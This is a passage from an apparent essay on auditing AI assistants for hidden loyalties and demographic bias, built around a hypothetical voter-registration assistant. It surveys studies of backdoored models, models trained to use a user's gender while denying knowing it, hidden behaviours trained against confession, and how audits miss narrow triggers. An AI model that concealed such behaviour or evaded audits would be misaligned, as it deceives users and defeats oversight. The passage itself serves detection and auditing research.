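These messages would differ in content as well as dialect, so the auditor also needs a second set, in which people who speak both dialects rewrite the same messages, as in a matched-guise test. The auditor can use the first set to see what happens to real users and the second to test whether their dialect is the cause.

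Having a language model play the users is much cheaper. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this by assigning a model an age, race, education, city and political type, and letting it run an account. The platform receives only the account's behaviour, so the identity is implied. But that behaviour reflects how the model portrays such a person, which may be a caricature.

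Those ideas can be very narrow. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 20 different characters from each of several groups and make everyday choices. In 48.6% of the 506 scenarios they kept, all 20 characters in at least one group chose the same option. At one event, for example, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. The researchers had searched for scenarios in which groups differed, so the models would probably be less uniform in other everyday decisions.

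People who speak the dialect are better judges than the general public of whether a message sounds like something they would write. Members of the public may accept cues because they match stereotypes they hold. When Alexander and colleagues asked 500 Americans which of the differences most deserved a review, some dismissed those that matched their own stereotypes. One thought it fitting that female characters were more likely to set off a siren when a stranger came to the door.

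The auditor should also use several kinds of cue, because each suggests other things besides race. If dialect, college and neighbourhood all make the assistant leave out the proof of address, race is the most likely common factor. If only dialect does, the assistant's poor comprehension of the dialect is still a good explanation.

### Checking what the model inferred

To measure the inference rate, the auditor copies each test conversation into a separate session and asks the model there who the user probably is, so that her question doesn't influence the answer she wants to test. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that direct questions can miss much of what the model infers, so she should also ask indirectly, for example by requesting a story about a festival in the user's community. If the two methods give different rates, she can report a range.

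*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as shopping assistants, giving them access to fictional users' profiles or inboxes and asking them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. Eight systematically recommended more expensive options when the same request came from a wealthier user. For flights, two of the smallest models showed gaps of only $13 and $14 between wealthier and less wealthy users.

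Qwen3.5-2B looked up the user's finances in only 30.2% of trials, so its small gap reveals little about how it would treat a user after reading that they were rich. GPT-5-nano found the financial information but made little use of it, which is better evidence of equal treatment. However, these logs show only that a model read a cue, and a model could read a bank statement without inferring anything about its owner.

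### Keeping the task the same

Every test user should ask the same question about the same county, through the civic group's real website and from ordinary accounts. The question must not hint at the trait. Alexander and colleagues checked for this by having two researchers read each scenario without knowing which trait it was meant to test. They re-examined 40 scenarios that might reveal the trait and dropped 26. They also excluded a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products" from tests of race, because it could associate race with being foreign.

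Some adaptation to users is welcome. A student, for example, might prefer a short, informal answer. This makes it harder to say what counts as a bad result. Srivastav and colleagues point out that the line between helpful personalisation and covert manipulation depends on the user and the situation, and that nobody has defined what a manipulation-free chatbot would look like.

The auditor can avoid most of this problem by measuring something that every user needs. Before seeing any answers, she lists what a complete answer for that county must include, such as the deadline, the form and the proof of address. She then counts missing items, ignoring differences in tone and length. Priyanshu and colleagues' study illustrates why a clear standard helps. A price gap alone doesn't prove harm, because a wealthy traveller might prefer a more expensive flight. But when users asked for the cheapest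 flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones.

Two further sets of test users help locate the problem. The first states the trait outright. If the assistant gives complete answers to people who say they are young and Black, but incomplete answers to people who only seem to be, an audit that states the user's identity would have missed the problem. This pattern could come from a planted rule or from ordinary prejudice against a dialect.

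The second set consists of near misses, like those in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. Each resembles the suspected trigger but lacks one part of it. For party P's assistant, near misses would include an older Black voter, a young White voter at the same college, and a young Black user asking how to get a library card. If the library answer is also incomplete, the assistant probably serves young Black users badly on every subject.

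### Telling a loyalty from ordinary bias

A gap between groups can't show whether anyone benefits from it, so the auditor has to vary whose interests are at stake as well as who is asking. Suppose two similar parties, P and Q, both do badly among young Black voters. The auditor could compare a county where P is in a close race with one where Q is in a close race and P has no candidate. Ordinary bias should produce about the same gap in both counties, while a loyalty to P should produce a larger gap in the county where P is running.

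The table shows invented rates of incomplete answers.

| Party in a close race | Cues to a young Black voter | No such cues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Q | 14% | 12% | 2 points |

The test statistic is the difference between the two gaps:

*D* = (22% − 12%) − (14% − 12%) = 8 points

The 2-point gap in Q's county is an estimate of ordinary bias, such as the assistant misreading the dialect. The other 8 points appear only where they would help P.

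The number of independent answers needed in each of the four cells is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / *D*²

where the sum covers all four rates. This gives 618 answers per cell, or 2,472 in total, for a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The simple comparison of two groups needed only 436 in total. The crossed test needs more because it combines the uncertainty of four rates instead of two, and because it looks for a smaller difference.

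Two counties can differ in other ways. P's county might have more complicated registration rules, which could cause more mistakes for anyone whose message is hard for the assistant to interpret. The auditor should therefore repeat the test in many pairs of counties, matching each pair's rules as closely as possible.

The test would miss a crude rule that omitted the proof of address for young Black voters everywhere, because the gap would be the same in both counties. The auditor could instead check other groups that vote heavily against P. If White graduate students are one of these groups and also get incomplete answers, prejudice against a dialect can't be the reason. She could also run the test on other companies' models, which are unlikely to share a loyalty to P.

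Even a clear positive result would show only that the omissions follow P's interests. It wouldn't prove that someone planted them.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, came fairly close to this design. They told 23 models to prioritize certain airlines, chosen at random for each trial, and varied whether the user's request hinted at a privileged or a disadvantaged background. The models then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a much cheaper unsponsored one. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to privileged users 64.1% of the time and to disadvantaged users 48.6%. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 74% and 27%, while Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike.

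Because the sponsors were random, no airline's reputation can explain the gap. But the two averages alone don't show that sponsorship had a stronger effect when the user seemed rich. Priyanshu and colleagues found that models steer wealthier users towards more expensive flights even without a sponsor. To separate the two effects, an auditor would need a second pair of rates for the same flights without sponsorship.

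Wu and colleagues chose the sponsor themselves and wrote it into the system prompt, but an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty has to guess the principal. Testing every combination of 25 principals and 20 kinds of user would take more than 1.2 million answers. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* raises the same problem, since each combination there took about 20 automated conversations plus scoring. It recommends starting with the most plausible combinations.

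The auditor can also look for a simple gap first, then run the crossed test only on the groups that show one. To detect a 10-point gap between each of 20 kinds of user and one reference group, she needs about 415 answers from each of the 21 groups, or 8,700 in all, including a correction for making 20 comparisons.

### When nobody knows the trait

If the auditor has no particular trait in mind, she can start with varied real conversations. She adds the same registration question to the end of each, as Kearney and colleagues did with their questions, and looks for what the conversations with incomplete answers have in common. Some pattern will appear by chance, so she has to confirm any pattern she finds on conversations she didn't use in the search.

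The scenarios in Alexander and colleagues' study are candidates of this kind. When a scenario showed no difference between groups, the researchers replaced it, up to three times, and didn't correct their significance tests for the extra attempts. They acknowledge that their collection doesn't show how common such differences are.

#### Searching for influences the model doesn't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for features that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasons. They applied their method to hiring, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests features that might matter. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one with more of the feature and one with less. A second model rejects a feature if the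 paired versions also differ in other ways. This step removed 42% of the suggested features.

The model under test then decides on both versions, and the method counts the pairs in which its decision changes. The test, known as McNemar's, is

χ² = (*n*₊ − *n*₋)² / (*n*₊ + *n*₋)

Here *n*₊ is the number of pairs in which only the first version succeeded, and *n*₋ is the number in which only the second did. Suppose the auditor of party P's assistant tested 2,000 messages in two dialects. In 90 pairs, the assistant left out the proof of address only when the message was in African American English, and in 40 pairs only when it was in standard English. The result would be 50² / 130, or 19.2. Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in 80,000 tests, so the finding would remain significant after a correction for 100 candidate features.

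Finally, the method discards any feature that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the changed decisions. In seven models, it found preferences for women and for minority applicants, much like those Karvonen and Marks had found by hand. It also found preferences that the earlier study had not tested, such as one model's preference for job applicants who speak Spanish and two models' preference for loan applications in formal language. The effects were small, about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

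The researchers also tested the method on biases they had planted by giving Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to favour or penalise certain features without mentioning them. The method detected 34 of the 40 biases and always identified the direction correctly.

This is encouraging, but each planted bias concerned a single feature, whereas Party P's rule requires two traits together and applies to one subject. The method can also only test features that the first model suggests. Its cues are machine-written and sometimes odd. One loan application, for example, gave an applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. An auditor looking for a loyalty should also keep the features that the model does mention, because the assistant could openly refer to someone as a student and still leave out the proof of address.

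#### Automated auditors

An automated auditor such as Petri can follow up on anything suspicious, but it may not write the kind of conversation that triggers the behaviour. Three of Lamerton and Roger's loyal models activated in more than half of the researchers' own test conversations, but in only 3 of 300 conversations with Petri.

The results also depend heavily on how the auditor is set up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to test whether models would cheat on impossible programming tasks, scoring the cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave Petri a real software project to draw on, the average score for one pairing of auditor and model fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the model's earlier behaviour, the score for another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of that increase seems to have come from a short summary included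 with the records, because the summary alone had nearly the same effect.

Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, and they didn't compare types of user. Still, a score that can more than triple because of background reading is a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves. Automated auditors are more useful for finding leads, which the auditor can then check with fixed messages and many repetitions.

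### Agents that read email and files

An agent that can read someone's inbox has far more evidence about them than a one-line question provides. Priyanshu and colleagues created 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in their finances, jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. Each made the same neutral requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago". When the models could see only the subject lines of emails, none of their recommendations differed significantly by wealth. After reading two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $248 more than the flights it recommended to poor ones.

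With the full inbox, that gap fell to $59. The researchers suggest that models open the financial emails first and that later emails weaken their effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, opened both financial emails in 97% of trials where it could read only two emails. An auditor should test several levels of access because full access doesn't always produce the largest gap.

Dense cues also make it harder to identify which one matters. Hiding the user's financial information removed most of the gap in flight prices, but hiding their job did not. Hiding their job also increased Claude Opus 4.8's gap in insurance prices from $284 to $317 a month. The models could apparently still infer wealth from the remaining cues, so an auditor who removes one cue at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them matters. It is safer to start with a neutral inbox and add cues, while logging which emails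 the agent opens.

The fictional users were clearly rich or clearly poor, which probably made them easier to tell apart than real people. The pattern was also similar in models from different companies, which suggests an ordinary cause rather than a loyalty.

Saved memories can affect an agent similarly. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) found that agents gave in to users' existing beliefs in 19.3% of tests without memory and in roughly 37.5% to 44.9% with it. Stored traits, such as cost-consciousness or risk tolerance, could also change how an agent used its tools, including whether it kept logs or asked for approval. The user might never see these settings, so an auditor has to compare the agent's actions as well as its answers. Running each test with memory on and off would show how much of a difference comes from its memory.

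In Alexander and colleagues' study, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made the same assumption about a real user might text a plumber instead of requesting a written estimate, which would leave the user with less evidence for a complaint. Small differences like this can add up. Alexander and colleagues told the model each character's identity, so an agent that has to infer it might behave differently.

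### What the audit should disclose

The auditor should publish enough detail for readers to judge what she could have missed. The table continues the invented example and shows what a report on party P's assistant might contain.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Cues | Messages from 200 voters in their own words, the same messages rewritten in the other dialect, and the names of three colleges |
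| Inference rates | The assistant took the user to be young and Black in 60% of conversations with cues and 10% without |
| Smallest detectable effect | 8 points between the two gaps, or 16 points among users whose cues changed the inference |
| Combinations left untested | Voters over 30, messages in Spanish, spoken questions, and every principal except party P |
| Searches | Every trait and county the auditor tried, including those that showed nothing |
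| Setup | The model version, dates, system prompt and accounts, and the full instructions for any automated auditor |

The 16 points come from dividing 8 by the difference in inference rates, as in the earlier calculations.

If the auditor published every test message, the supplier or whoever planted the rule could train the assistant to answer those messages well. She could instead publish half of them and give the rest to a regulator or a second auditor, who could use them to test the next version.

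## What can access to a model's internals and training add?

With access to the internals of party P's assistant, an auditor can keep a voter's message the same, change only the assistant's inference about the voter, and see whether the line about proof of address disappears. Comparing cues can't do this, because changing the cue also changes the message. Access has helped less in finding hidden behaviour that the auditor hasn't already guessed. In the largest comparison so far, the best tools didn't use the model's internals. Methods that use them have detected behaviour triggered by fixed phrases, topics and things users say openly, but nobody appears to have tried them on a loyalty triggered by dialect.

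### Changing the inference but not the text

To run this causal test, the auditor records the model's activations on messages from young Black voters and from other voters. The difference between the two averages gives her a direction *d*, scaled to length 1, and a distance Δ between the groups along it. While the model reads a test message, she replaces its activations *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + αΔ*d*

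Setting α to 1 moves a typical message from the second group to the first, and −1 does the reverse. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) uses this formula to change the language in which a model answers. As a control, it repeats each push with the same strength in a random direction. The model's activations contain 2,048 numbers, and in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to *d*. An auditor needs the same control, because if random pushes also produce incomplete answers, she has only shown that disturbing the model produces them.

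The table continues the invented figures for party P's assistant. The assistant gives incomplete advice to 10% of users by mistake, and the rate is 20 percentage points higher among users it believes are young and Black. Misreading dialect adds another 2 points. The table assumes that every push succeeds.

| Message | Incomplete advice when pushed towards "young and Black" | Incomplete advice when pushed away | Difference |
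|---|---|---|---|
| In African American English | 32% | 12% | 20 points |
| In standard English | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Each row shows the effect of the inference, and each column shows the 2 points that dialect adds directly. Comparing cues can't separate these two effects. The causal test also needs fewer answers, because the auditor no longer depends on the assistant noticing the cues. It takes about 60 answers per group, while comparing cues takes 218 even when the cues are strong.

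The auditor could also change the strength of the inference gradually. Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, describe a way to set a graded quantity inside a model to a chosen value. When they edited verb bias, which is how strongly a verb favours one sentence structure over another, the structures the model then used shifted. If an auditor raised the "young and Black" signal in small steps, ordinary prejudice would probably make the answers worse gradually, whereas a planted rule might have no effect until the signal passed a certain level.

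### How the test can mislead

The direction may also encode attributes other than the trait. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues on GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model, in which changing the gender in a biography could also change the person's profession. Pushing the model towards "Black" might likewise push it towards "poorly educated", and the assistant might shorten its answer because of the assumed education. One precaution is to find the direction with one kind of cue and test it on another. Karvonen and Marks did this when they found a race direction in artificial examples and used it to remove a preference for historically Black colleges.

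A push can also be too strong. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives an example in which a strong push produced a reply that passed an automatic check but no longer answered the user's question, while weaker pushes produced sensible replies. In an audit of party P's assistant, a garbled answer might leave out the proof of address and be mistaken for evidence of the rule, so someone should read a sample of the answers.

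The direction can change meaning over a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. For questions on that subject, such as whether the model has conscious experiences, the true and false answers swapped sides, while general science questions were largely unaffected. Pushing along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues studied truth and ethics, not impressions of the user, and a question about registration may be only one message long. But an auditor who tests longer conversations should find the direction again at each length.

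If changing a model's activations doesn't change its answers, the auditor may have changed them in the wrong place. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, compared how Mistral 7B represents 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, with how those groups answer surveys. One small component in the eleventh layer arranged the groups much as their survey answers do. But when Robbani changed the activations one layer at a time, the pair of traits that the model represented most accurately had no reliable effect on its answers. The clearest effect came from one of the pairs it represented least accurately. Zhou and colleagues also found signals that their model encoded but didn't use. An auditor should therefore test every layer, not only the one where a linear probe works best, and correct for the number of tests.

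A clear positive result doesn't prove that anyone planted a rule either, because ordinary prejudice could work through the same signal. To tell the two apart, the auditor can check whether the push makes answers worse only in counties where worse answers would help party P.

### Using a trait and denying it

A model can use information about a user in its answers but reply, when asked, that it doesn't have that information. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to do this with the user's gender. When a user asks how much iron to eat, one version gives the recommendation for women (18 milligrams a day) and the other gives the one for men (8 milligrams). When asked "What is my gender?", both reply that they can't determine it.

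Cywiński and colleagues then compared methods for extracting the secret. For each method, a smaller model read the method's output and an exchange in which the user had asked about the secret directly, then guessed the gender. The researchers had told it that the secret was a gender, so random guessing would succeed half the time.

| What the smaller model received besides the exchange | Uses internals? | Correct guesses |
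|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 50.5% |
| A reply given after many examples of assistants revealing secrets | No | 56.1% |
| A reply given with random noise added to the activations | Yes | 57.1% |
| The words that a middle layer was closest to predicting | Yes | 66.2% |
| Descriptions of the features active in a middle layer | Yes | 87.0% |
| A reply whose opening words the researchers had written | No | 95.5% |
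| The user's next message, as written by the model | No | 97.7% |

The features in the fifth row come from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, most of which a person can interpret. The feature descriptions were almost as useful when users asked everyday questions, giving 85.4% correct guesses compared with 51.8% from the exchange alone. Descriptions from Gemma before the special training gave 50%, so the signal came from that training.

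The two best methods don't use internals, but they do require control over the format of the conversation, which not every service allows. They were also tested on an easier problem than auditing party P's assistant. Training had fixed the gender for each version, so it was the same in every conversation, whatever the user wrote. Party P's assistant has to make a new inference about each voter, and in the auditor's own chat it may not have made one. The smaller model also had only to choose between two options for a known trait. Similar techniques almost always failed on Lamerton and Roger's loyal models when the auditor didn't know whom the loyalty served.

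The methods could help with the narrower task of measuring the inference rate. After a test conversation, the auditor could start the assistant's reply with words such as "The person writing to me is probably" and let the assistant finish the sentence. That might reveal an impression that the assistant would deny if asked.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of auditing tools. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or inventing citations. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

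An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to plain chat | Uses internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing varied pieces of text, with no chat format | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages in varied conversations | No | 53.2% |
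| Completing replies with varied openings | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations with the automated auditor Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than plain chat. The agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used text completion, it never tried it.

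Tools that use internals helped only with some models. Among models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the model had learned its behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference when it had learned from conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by about 4 points for both kinds of model. Pushing models towards honesty did particularly badly because they admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Feature descriptions did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. They raised the agent's successes from 1 run in 16 to 8, though two of the tools that don't use internals reached 15.

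One of the 14 behaviours is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. It depends on the topic, so any user can trigger it. In another, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Plain chat rarely exposed this second behaviour, and none of the tools that use internals helped. Three of those tools read activations from the same 50 general questions, which gave the model no reason to think it was talking to an Anthropic researcher, so there was probably nothing for them to find. Auditors with access to the internals still need to show the model the right kind of user.

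Having the model write the user's messages did expose the behaviour, in 15 of 16 runs for one version and 14 of 16 for another. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data, and the agent then tested how the model treated such people. Similarly, if party P's assistant had learned its rule from conversations with young Black voters, the user messages it wrote might contain more African American English than those from the model the supplier started with. That would be harder to notice than the word "Anthropic", because an auditor would have to count features of the dialect over many messages.

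Some of these test models may not be good tests. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models based on Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, using criteria they had registered in advance. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate reliably more than 20 percentage points above ordinary Qwen's. Only 7 of the 13 passed. The model loyal to Russia failed, so an auditor who found nothing wrong with that version might not be at fault. The model that favours Anthropic researchers passed, which makes it a better test for audits of user-dependent behaviour, although its users state their employer. The success rates in the table come from the larger Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than ordinary Llama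 did.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

An auditor with no idea what to look for could search for anything the suspect model does that a clean model can't learn to imitate from ordinary conversations. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat messages until its activations match the suspect's. The training minimises

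*L* = (1/*N*) Σₓ Σₗ ‖*rₗ*(*x*) − *sₗ*(*x*)‖²

where *rₗ*(*x*) and *sₗ*(*x*) are the activations of the clean model and the suspect in layer *l* at the end of message *x*, and *N* is the number of messages. Ordinary messages almost never meet the activation condition of a hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except that behaviour. The auditor then gives both models new messages and scores each one by how much their activations differ:

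score(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*rₗ*(*x*), *sₗ*(*x*))]

The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction. Suppose it is 0.998 in each of 28 layers for a recipe request and 0.98 in each layer for a message that triggers the hidden behaviour. Adding up the differences from 1 would give scores of 0.056 and 0.56, so the second message would stand out.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten messages. The model that wrote the messages was given no information about any hidden behaviour, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers ranked the groups by score and measured how near the top the relevant ones were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Three of the suspect models had backdoors triggered by something about the user. One answers openly racist messages with sexist content, one becomes romantic with users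 in acute emotional distress, and one favours redistribution when users who say they have a federal job ask about policy.

| Activation condition | Ranking quality (random order) | Messages that meet the condition | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is openly racist | 0.73 (0.28) | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| The user reveals acute distress | 0.75 (0.28) | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| The user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.62 (0.31) | 7.0 | 3.7 |

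The last two columns show how many standard deviations higher the messages scored than ordinary ones. The rankings were also much better than chance among the ten highest groups, which an auditor would read first. On that measure, the three suspects scored between 0.32 and 0.62, compared with about 0.02 for a random order.

Of the three, the federal job is the closest to party P's rule because it combines a trait with a topic. It was the hardest to rank, but its near misses also scored well above ordinary messages. An auditor who had found only part of the condition would therefore have had reason to look further.

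In all three cases, however, the user says something that reveals the trait. The tests also used only models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Results were weaker for two Chinese models that Haselhorst and colleagues had not altered. Messages on politically sensitive Chinese topics stood out moderately in Qwen2.5 and hardly at all in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The method can't show whether anyone intended these topics to stand out, and Haselhorst and colleagues warn that finding nothing doesn't prove a model is safe.

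### How quickly a model learns the behaviour

Kane and colleagues' own method doesn't require the auditor to know what triggers the behaviour. She writes blatant examples of the behaviour she suspects, trains the model on them briefly, and lets the training change only a small random share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context should learn to show it everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. For a share *p*, they calculate

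*R* = *e*(*p*) / *e*(100%)

where *e* is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training. If *R* is near 1 for a small *p*, the model needed little change to learn the behaviour.

The researchers first built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the system prompt said that nobody would review its answers, and the other never misbehaved. Ten attempts to make the models reveal themselves, using techniques like those in AuditBench, failed to distinguish the two models in each pair. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished them for all five behaviours. In one pair, the hidden behaviour was answering a practical question without warning about a danger that the user had mentioned, which is similar to leaving out the proof of address.

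The method also separated all seven AuditBench models that passed the screening from ordinary Qwen, including the one that favours Anthropic researchers. The training examples for that model praised everyday plans that the evidence contradicted, such as a shop display that had reduced the number of visitors, and had nothing to do with Anthropic. The auditor therefore didn't need to know which users got special treatment.

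This would help with party P's assistant. An auditor could train both the assistant and the model its supplier started from on registration answers that omit the proof of address, and see which learns faster. She would have to guess the omission, but not the voters, the cues or the principal. An assistant that already makes this mistake for 10% of users might also learn it quickly for innocent reasons, so she could compare how quickly the two models learn omissions that no party would care about, such as a polling place's parking instructions. Kane and colleagues don't know how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and it can't identify whom the behaviour affects.

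### From phrases to dialects

For a fixed phrase, an auditor may be able to read part of the trigger from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect, which leaves the change that training made, Δ*W*. For each token *k* (a word or part of a word), the method calculates how strongly that change acts on it:

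σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

where *x*(*k*) represents the token as it reaches a given layer, and the average covers the relevant weights in that layer. Some tokens score highly after any training, so Khilar compares each score with the mean μ(*k*) and standard deviation *s*(*k*) from a few models that had ordinary training:

*z*(*k*) = [σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)] / *s*(*k*)

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest *z* out of 49,152 was "ledger". The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, and the method did not require running the suspect model. Khilar tried the method with and without the comparison with ordinary models in three cases. It found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

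The triggers were two-word phrases in models of at most 0.5 billion parameters, all trained on one artificial task. The high scores also mark the trigger but don't cause it to work. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The method might find a rule that responds to the name of a college, which is also a short fixed phrase, but it seems unsuited to dialect. In "I be so happy", the word that marks African American English is "be". It is one of the most common words in English and marks the dialect only because of how the speaker uses it, which a ranking of single tokens can't represent.

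Haselhorst and colleagues' method scores whole messages, so it has a better chance, but two complications would arise. The assistant may form an impression of every user, whatever they ask about. The clean model would then learn to imitate that part from ordinary chats, and only the reaction to registration questions would stand out. The clean model might also imitate the suspect less well on African American English simply because ordinary chats contain so little of it. An auditor could allow for this by scoring messages in both dialects about both registration and library cards. If *D* is the average score for a set of messages, the quantity of interest is

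(*D* for dialect, registration − *D* for standard, registration) − (*D* for dialect, library − *D* for standard, library)

General difficulty with the dialect should raise both differences about equally and cancel out, whereas a rule about registration should raise only the first. Repeating the measurement on another assistant that the supplier built from the same model without the suspect data would show how large a result to expect by chance.

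If any of these tests points to a rule, the supplier's records can help explain where it came from. If the supplier kept earlier versions of the assistant, the auditor can run the causal test on each one. If pushing towards "young and Black" first makes the advice worse in the fourth version, she can start with the data and staff access logs from between the third and the fourth. She then also has much less training data to search, which was the most successful defence in Lamerton and Roger's tests.
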